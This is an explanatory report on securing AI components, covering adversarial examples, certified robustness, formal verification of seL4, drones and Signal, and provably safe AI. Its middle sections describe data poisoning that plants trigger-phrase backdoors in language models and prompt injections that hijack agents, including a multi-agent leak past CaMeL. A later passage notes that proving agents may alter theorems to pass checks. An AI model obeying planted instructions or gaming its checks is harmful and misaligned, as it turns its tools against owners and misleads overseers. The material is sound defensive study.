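Nobody can specify what the learned models in a battery's control loop should do as exactly as they can specify the battery's 50-megawatt limit. Even if a model's code runs as written, on sound hardware and with no intruder, the model may still miss a pedestrian or forecast a price that leads to a bad trade.

### The missing specification

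Part of the driving task is easy to specify. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. Engineers could prove that a program brakes whenever anything on its list of detected objects is closer than that. Formal driving policies, like the example Hasan gives, assume that the scene is already encoded as objects and speeds. But a camera produces pixel values, and a learned model has to turn them into the list. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the car hits her even though the braking program works as proved.

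To specify what a learned pedestrian detector should do, someone would have to define which images contain a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, in carnival costumes or half hidden behind vans. Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images. Developers instead collect labelled examples and train the model to reproduce the labels, which leaves the right answer for every other image unspecified. A sound trade is even harder to define because it depends on unknown future prices.

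Researchers therefore usually try to prove a weaker property, that a model's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. A classifier *F* is robust at an input *x* within distance *ε* if *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every input *x*′ no further than *ε* from *x*. For images, the distance is usually either the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A robust answer can still be wrong. For example, a model may mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post in the original image and in every image within distance *ε* of it.

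### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why even a very simple model can fail this test. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and gives one answer if the total is positive and another if it is negative. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most *ε* lowers the total most by subtracting *ε* from every pixel with a positive weight and adding *ε* to every pixel with a negative one. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the total falls by *εmn*, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even if *ε* stays the same.

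A simple model might classify a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying each pixel's value, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Suppose the total for one image is 0.30, which means "pedestrian". An attacker can lower the total by 1/255 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 0.39, by changing each pixel by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The total is then −0.09 and the answer changes, though nobody could see the difference in the image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.004, so a model that copes well with noise can still fail against an attacker.

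Deep networks stack many such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks take, which contradicts this assumption. Another explanation, summarised in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label in ordinary images but that small deliberate changes can spoil.

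Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits, but that figure applies only to the attack they used. Stronger attacks later broke many defences of this general kind (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*), which is the main reason to look for proofs instead.

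### Proving bounds on a network

A guarantee is easy to prove for the linear classifier. If its total is *s*, and *K* is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then no change with a Euclidean length below |*s*|/*K* can flip the answer. In the example *K* is 1, so the guarantee covers any change shorter than 0.30 but not the attack, which had a length of 0.39.

For a deep network, a verifier can work out, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could take. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs the larger of *x* − 0.5 and zero, another outputs the larger of 0.5 − *x* and zero, and the network adds the two. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so the verifier calculates that the sum is at most 0.2. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two neurons are never active together, but the calculation treats them separately.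 The method can therefore miss some true properties of a network, but any property it does prove holds if the arithmetic is right.

If the range of *x* is split at 0.5, only one neuron can be active in each half, so the bound falls to 0.1, which is exact. With enough splits, a verifier can always either prove such a property for a network of this type or find an input that breaks it. However, each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools combine quick bounds with as few splits as possible.

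In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of these verification tools settled all 186 questions about a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and others went unanswered. The property being checked held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so experts could write meaningful specifications for them.

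The same is true of some networks for power grids. One set in the competition predicts how to run a grid's generators, and the tools checked how far the predictions could stray from the rules of power balance and the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The best tool proved 62 of 69 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the variations in demand it considered did not exactly match physical laws.

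Results on images were more mixed. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the winning tool proved all 18 of the network's properties, though some allowed a change to only one pixel. On traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, and the winner found counterexamples in 36. The traffic-sign networks may not be typical of the ones in cars, because they use very coarse weights to run on cheap hardware.

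A guarantee about a neural network depends on the verification tool being correct, and some tools in the competition gave wrong answers. The second-placed tool, which researchers at Stony Brook University created with Anthropic's coding agent, gave no wrong answers. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

The method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, randomised smoothing, works with a network of any size or design. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the network gives the top answer with probability *pA* and the runner-up with probability *pB*. Then no change to the image can alter the majority answer if its Euclidean length is less than

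*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps most of the old one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst network for a given shift is a linear one with its boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, a shift of length *d* lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5), which reaches one half when *d* is 0.64. They also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

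Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them from samples, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Large radii also require many runs of the network. If it gives the same answer for 100 noisy copies, one can be 99.9% confident only that *pA* is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 copies the radius rises to 1.6, but certifying 30 camera images a second would take 300,000 runs a second.

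Another approach is to design the network so that its output cannot change by more than a known multiple of the change in its input. A single run then gives a certificate with no sampling error, as with the linear classifier. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this approach and smoothing as the current state of the art when changes to the input are measured by Euclidean distance.

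### Why a certificate does not cover a sticker

Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any change to the image within a stated distance.

| Test images | Change covered | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 per pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
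| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 per pixel | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Euclidean length 0.5 | 67% | 49% | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 1.0 | 57% | 37% | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 3.0 | 44% | 12% | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |

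Training a network to be robust tends to make it less accurate. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the one trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classifies only 57% correctly even without an attack. The trade-off is improving. Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, for changes of length 1.0, by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of the same type.

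Network size is no longer the main obstacle, but the distances covered by the proofs are still very small. Within a Euclidean length of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by about 8 brightness levels each, out of 255. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each by half the brightness range makes a change of length 0.5 × 50, or 25. The proofs don't cover ordinary movement either. In one of the competition's tasks, the best tools proved that a robot's camera would keep recognising an object in 93 of 100 cases, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or equally tiny rotations. By comparison, a false laser echo can make an object appear metres from any real one.

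Certificates can also cover other kinds of change. In 2022 Chong Xiang and colleagues at Princeton published PatchCleanser, which covers parts of an image in turn and checks whether the answer stays the same. It certified 62% of ImageNet images against any square patch covering 2% of the image. Such a patch is much closer to a real sticker, but attackers can also use larger stickers, several at once or a projector. Someone still has to specify the permitted changes in advance, so the problem of the missing specification remains.

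Even a narrow certificate is useful because, within its distance, it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Attackers must also make larger changes, which people or other sensors are more likely to notice.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone certifies it, by altering its training data. If some training photos show stop signs with a small yellow square and are labelled "speed limit", the model may learn to misread any stop sign with such a square, yet still pass every test on ordinary signs. A robustness certificate for ordinary signs would not reveal this, because the square is a larger change than the certificate covers.

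This attack, called data poisoning, may require few examples. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. That number hardly changed between models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues expect such attacks to become more likely as AI systems become more valuable targets.

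Limited guarantees are also possible against poisoned training data. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. A poisoned example can then affect only one model. If 80 of 100 models vote "stop sign" and 20 vote "speed limit", an attacker has to poison at least 30 parts to change the result. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

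### Why language models follow planted instructions

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. If an outage notice contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, nothing in this process prevents the model from following it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, one of its technical directors, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that older attack by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can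 train a model to prioritise its owner's instructions, or mark which text is data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because an outsider can trick them into using the powers they hold. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong choice.

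Tests of existing defences support this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers note that defences against data poisoning have failed in similar ways.

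They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so a defence that failed their tests may still stop less determined attackers. But even a low success rate offers little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. For this reason, David C also recommends watching for failed attempts.

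### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Developers can also accept that a model will sometimes be deceived and restrict the actions that can follow. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich did this in 2025 with a design called CaMeL, which uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks the owner's rules before every action.

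If an operator asks such a system to summarise the day's outage notices and email the summary to the shift manager, the plan contains only those steps. An instruction hidden in a notice cannot add a command to open a breaker, because the model that writes the plan never receives the notice. This protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so cleverer wording does not help the attacker. The attacker can still put false information in the summary and mislead the manager.

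The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected each of three agents with CaMeL and still got one to send private data to an outsider. The first agent retrieved a planted instruction from a database, and the second included it in a message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

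On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the new channels. Someone unaware of the flaw might have thought 0.2% was safe enough. The extra protection made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

CaMeL also has smaller gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that it can lose track of secret information when a program branches. For example, a program might set a marker to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a customer's balance is above $1,000. If the marker stays "no", CaMeL doesn't flag it as depending on a secret, but anyone who knows the rule and reads the marker can tell that the balance is $1,000 or less. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans use a form of the programming language Python, whose flexibility makes it difficult to give strong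 guarantees about how information flows.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses another limit of CaMeL, which checks each action only when it is about to happen. CaMeLoT converts the whole plan into a mathematical model and checks every path through it before anything runs. It can confirm, for instance, that no path disconnects a computer without approval. A rule like this is easy to write down, unlike a classifier's judgement of an image. The check is deliberately cautious about loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

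The NCSC and the designers of CaMeL partly agree. David C doubts that anyone can make a model impossible to deceive, and he cites the CaMeL paper when he recommends restricting what a deceived model can do. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues also ranked permission rules for AI agents third among priorities in AI security, though some of the study's authors work for companies that could profit from such rules.

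It is less clear how much useful work a restricted model can do. Summarising notices suits CaMeL because the steps are known in advance. But if an assistant is told to carry out whatever repairs a manufacturer's bulletin requires, it has to take its steps from the bulletin. The operator must then trust the manufacturer, approve each step or limit the assistant to actions that would be safe even if the bulletin were forged.

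## Software proved secure: what the proofs cover and what they leave out

Designs such as CaMeL use ordinary software to limit the damage if an attacker deceives the language model. The battery's 50-megawatt limit does the same. If that software has a flaw, the protection fails, so engineers want stronger evidence than tests can give. Formal verification provides a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification on every input. Until recently, these proofs took experts years even for small programs, but in 2026 AI began writing most of them.

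### A proof about one small function

Suppose the battery's software passes every request through a function called *cap*. Requests are in megawatts, positive for discharging and negative for charging. If the request *r* is above 50, the function returns 50; otherwise it returns *r*.

The engineer first writes a specification: for every whole number *r*, *cap*(*r*) ≤ 50. The proof then has two cases. If *r* is above 50, the function returns 50, which meets the limit. If *r* is 50 or less, the function returns *r*, which also meets it. There are no other cases, so the property holds for every request. Testing could not show this in practice, because a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

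A proof about a program that repeats a step needs an invariant, a statement that stays true after every repetition. Suppose a program shares the capacity of a 100-megawatt line among a queue of batteries. It starts with a total of zero and grants each request only if the new total would be at most 100. The invariant is that the total is at most 100. This is true at the start and no step can make it false, so it stays true however many batteries join the queue.

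The engineer then writes the program, specification and proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. A small program inside the assistant, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It rejects any proof with a gap, whether an expert or an AI wrote it.

The checker would accept the proof about *cap*, but the function is still dangerous because the specification sets no limit on charging. A request of −1,000 passes through unchanged and orders the battery to charge at 1,000 megawatts. Requiring a result between −50 and 50 would expose the mistake, but a function that always returned zero would also meet that requirement. The engineer therefore also has to require that any request within the limits comes out unchanged.

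The proof assumes *r* is a whole number that can be any size, but a computer stores numbers in limited space. Suppose another part of the software converts the result to kilowatts and stores it as a signed 16-bit number, which can be at most 32,767. On most machines, a result of 50,000 kilowatts would then be stored as −15,536, and an order to discharge at full power would become an order to charge. To rule this out, the engineer needs a proof that covers the conversion and uses an accurate model of the machine.

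That model belongs to the trusted base, along with the hardware and the proof checker. Engineers try to keep the trusted base small but sometimes enlarge it to save time. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a calculation so large that the researchers let Lean accept results from compiled code, which its proof checker does not examine. They found that Lean did not check whether this code matched the definitions in the proof. In a toy example with outdated code, they got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement.

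### seL4

The best-known program proved secure is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything else. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, explains in *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) what his team proved.

The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems, because it does very little. It divides memory and processor time among programs and lets them communicate only through channels the system's designer has allowed. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as separate programs.

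A program on seL4 can use a channel or a piece of memory only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel issues and programs cannot forge. On a grid battery, the designer could give the capability for the inverter only to the program that enforces the 50-megawatt limit. An attacker who took over the trading software could then reach the inverter only by sending requests through that program.

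One proof about seL4 shows that its C code does what the specification requires, which rules out crashes and the memory errors behind many attacks. Others show that a system meeting the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another shows that the compiled program behaves as the C code should, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The first proof, of the C code, took 11 person-years, not counting tools that the team could reuse. It had 200,000 lines, about 24 for each of the 8,500 lines of C. Heiser says the effort was no greater than for conventional high-assurance software, which comes with no proof. But he also says the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. By that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would have taken 1,100 person-years.

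The seL4 proofs hold only if a small amount of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work as modelled. They cover only systems that use a single processor core, and do not cover Rowhammer or timing leaks such as Spectre. A newer version of seL4, which can guarantee processor time to critical tasks, was still unproved in March 2026, though Heiser expected a proof in 2027.

The kernel also cannot check whether a permitted command is sensible. If an AI assistant holds the capability to open a breaker and a hidden instruction tricks it into doing so, seL4 will deliver the command.

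### Attacks on a proved drone and helicopter

In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, DARPA tested whether proofs could protect real vehicles. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a contest between researchers who rebuilt the vehicles' software and professional hackers who attacked it. When the programme began, the hackers could take over the vehicles remotely.

The researchers started with a hobbyist's quadcopter. Its software was a single block, so an attacker who broke into any part could reach the rest. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided the software on one of its computers into separate partitions. The hackers attacked the new version and failed.

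The next vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The hackers quickly got into its computer system, though Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could. The hackers then moved from there to the flight-control computer, which gave them control of the whole aircraft.

After the researchers rebuilt the helicopter's software, the hackers spent six weeks trying to break in again and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, but they could not get out of it or disrupt any other part of the helicopter. DARPA repeated this test in flight with two test pilots on board. The hackers failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to try to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and according to Heiser nobody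 managed it.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain how the defence worked in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. Each aircraft had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera, and a separate flight computer. The mission computer ran seL4, which enforced the partitions. The researchers split the claim "The UAV executes only unmodified commands from the ground station" into two parts. The first was that the encryption was correct, and the second was that every command passed through the decryption software before taking effect. A tool checked the second part by tracing every route messages could take through the design. The researchers also rewrote critical code in Ivory, a language they had designed to prevent common memory errors.

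The hackers had all the design documents, models, analysis results and source code, which is more than most real attackers would have. Their failure is therefore strong evidence that the rebuilt systems were secure. It is weaker evidence that the proofs made them secure, because the researchers also added partitions and a safer language, and nobody attacked a version that had those improvements but no proofs. The hackers also reported flaws during the project, so the researchers could fix them before the next round.

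### What the helicopter's defence assumed

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it. They thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. The proofs therefore do not protect against someone who steals an authorised user's identity, and the researchers write that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" in that case.

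They also assumed that an attacker can always jam the radio link or flood the receiver with messages, so they could not guarantee that commands would arrive. Instead, they required the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and follow a set procedure when it loses contact. An aircraft could meet both requirements while false satellite signals led it off course.

The quadcopter's flight computer ran a small operating system that researchers had verified. Little Bird's hardware required VxWorks, an unverified commercial system. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between VxWorks and the outside world. A flaw in VxWorks was therefore harmless only if attackers had no other way to reach it, such as a maintenance cable.

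### xv6 and the falling cost of proofs

MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that AI reduced the work of verifying xv6, a small operating system that the university uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method.

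Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, helped write the proofs. The two researchers planned the work in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agent were about three times as long as their paper. If both worked full-time and had no other help, the project took less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for the first seL4 proof.

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines per line of code, ten times as many as that first seL4 proof. This is partly because it covers more, including several processor cores working at once, a file system and sudden power failures. But the length matters less now, because nobody has to read a proof that a machine has checked.

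The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official mathematical model of the processor. That model is part of the trusted base, so if the researchers had missed the bug, their proof could have been valid for the model but not for the real processor.

One proof shows that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. It covers the compiled program and how the processor handles it, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. No program running on xv6 can corrupt the kernel's memory.

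This theorem restricts what the system may do but does not require it to do anything, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's data. The first gap would matter in a grid battery, because a controller that froze while idle would never exceed 50 megawatts but would also fail to respond when the grid's frequency dropped.

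Proofs of cryptographic code have become cheaper too. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of code. At three dollars a line, proofs for a program as long as the original seL4 would cost about $25,000, though a kernel is probably harder to verify than cryptographic code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a system that produced all the required proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. People still had to supply the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts.

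Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). They mainly show that the libraries won't crash, so a proved library could still give wrong answers.

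### The proof of Signal's encryption

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about widely used code for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other apps. As Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) explain in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, AI agents verified the protocol's core protections down to individual machine instructions in four weeks.

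People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). One goal was to protect messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily compromises a phone. Agents then wrote the proofs and selected about 1% of the material for people to check again.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides the result into two parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the compiled code carries it out correctly. (DeepMind's own summary mentions only "over three million lines".)

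The researchers also tested their specifications by putting two old bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. If the specifications had been too weak to exclude those bugs, the agents might have proved the altered versions secure instead. The test cannot show whether the specifications would exclude other kinds of bug.

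The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, according to Libnanews. That is far less than the 6.5 million lines of proof, but three times the length of the C code in the first seL4 proof. The proof also relies on the basic cryptographic operations being secure, and proving that nobody can break them is a separate mathematical problem.

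The proof covers Signal's encryption library, not the whole app. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof would probably not catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages. An attacker who has taken over a phone can also read messages on its screen, however good the encryption is.

Each new version of the code needs a new check. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about one part of Signal's code, which are checked again whenever an engineer changes that part. The checks flag any change that breaks a proved property, so the guarantee does not go out of date unnoticed. DeepMind hopes to apply its method to power grid software, where updates are rarer but mistakes can cause physical damage.

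### Flaws outside the proved code

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that did not compress anything, but other proofs cover the compression method.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean. The blog's author removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent look for flaws. The agent ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Compression programs written in older languages have had such errors for decades.

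It did find two flaws elsewhere. One let a malicious file crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on, so it affected far more than lean-zip. Every proof about such a program assumes that the runtime works, which makes the runtime part of the trusted base.

The result supports the proofs, since more than 100 million tests could not break what they covered. But an attacker could still use a flaw in the parts they left out. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for xv6 and Signal, leave out less because they also cover whatever the compiler adds to the program. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Alperen Keles welcomes this approach but says that the trusted base is still huge, because it includes models of the processor and often of the operating system.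 He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they had to trust.

### When AI writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into deciding what to prove. DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications, according to Tom's Hardware. AI can write specifications too, but a proof checker cannot verify that a specification matches what people want.

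*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways in which AI-written specifications can go wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. The first problem is that the AI's model of a program may not match the program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that the database Etcd uses to keep its copies in agreement, Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, nearly all such specifications were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on how well they matched the real code.

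The other danger is a theorem that is true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. An AI tool translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version was provable even though the original statement is false.

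In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean code, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. A company that relied on Lean's checker alone could therefore prove many theorems that differ from the ones it intended, without getting an error message.

An agent may also change the theorem to make it easier to prove. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which helps to prove that real-time software meets its deadlines, uses a separate program to check that the agent has left the original statement unchanged and has not used a command that bypasses the proof. This check cannot correct a theorem that was wrong from the start.

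People have to read the specification to check it. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, warned against a world in which "AI is generating the goals and AI is generating the proofs", according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. Tolmach and Klaus recommend producing a program's model from its code by fixed translation rules, as a compiler does, because correcting a faulty rule fixes every translation that used it. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.

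Even careful reviewers can overlook something. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. A reviewer could easily forget the limit on the battery's charging rate, but adding it is simple. Listing everything that an AI assistant in a control room should never do would be much harder.

### Proofs for whole AI systems

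Some researchers want to go further and prove that entire AI systems are safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only way to guarantee control of AI that is more capable than people. Their argument relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful but untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people could then check the proof with a simple program they trust.

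One proposal for neural networks is to use AI to work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Hardware that detects tampering would then run only programs that came with a valid proof. Nobody is known to have done such a rewrite for a network as large as those used in self-driving cars.

Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has since taken on a more modest task, Signal Shot, a public project with Signal and the organisation that develops Lean to verify the Signal protocol and its code (Lean FRO, 2026). The foundation plans to verify the abstract protocol and the individual functions first, then prove that the two match.

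*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader framework. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For the battery, the world model would include the cells, the line and the rest of the grid, and the specification might be that no line overheats.

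Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove claims about it. Software is easier to model because engineers build processors to follow exact rules, but many of the dangers people fear most from AI lie outside the computer. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a reliable model of how it affects the human body.

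Dickson added that a model needs accurate measurements of the world it describes, which are hard to get. Guarantees about physical systems are also hard to pass on. Anyone can download a program with its proof and check both, but a proof about a robot is of little use to a buyer who cannot confirm that the robot matches the design and that its parts have not worn out.

One reply is that an inexact model can still be useful if its errors are on the safe side. The car in the earlier example needed about 19 metres to stop if it could slow by 6 metres per second every second. If engineers know only that the figure lies between 4 and 8, they can assume 4 and allow 28 metres. The proof then holds for every road surface in that range. But on ice, where the figure may be only 1, the car would need more than 112 metres and the proof no longer applies.

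In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used this approach on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that was still in development. They worked out when its advice would keep two planes apart, and proved their result for a simplified model of how planes move. Although the proof did not cover everything that can happen in the air, comparing the result with the advice the system actually gave revealed cases where the advice was unsafe.

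Supporters can also point out that testing, like proof, depends on assumptions about the world, and that a proof forces engineers to write them down. The framework from Dalrymple and colleagues allows for uncertain models and probabilities, so it does not require certainty. But those probabilities are only as reliable as the models used to calculate them.

Dickson's objection is strongest against broad goals, such as proving that an AI will never harm anyone, and much weaker against a narrow limit on a machine that engineers understand well. The HACMS researchers proved properties of the software that decides which commands can reach a helicopter's flight computer. They did not try to prove that the helicopter would never crash, and left the flying to the pilots and ordinary engineering.

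The advances of 2026 have largely resolved a separate concern about provably safe AI, that the proofs would take too long to write. They have done less to resolve Dickson's objection, because an AI that can produce millions of lines of proof in a month still has to get its facts about roads, batteries and human bodies from measurements.

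## AI defenders: finding flaws, repairing them and responding to attacks

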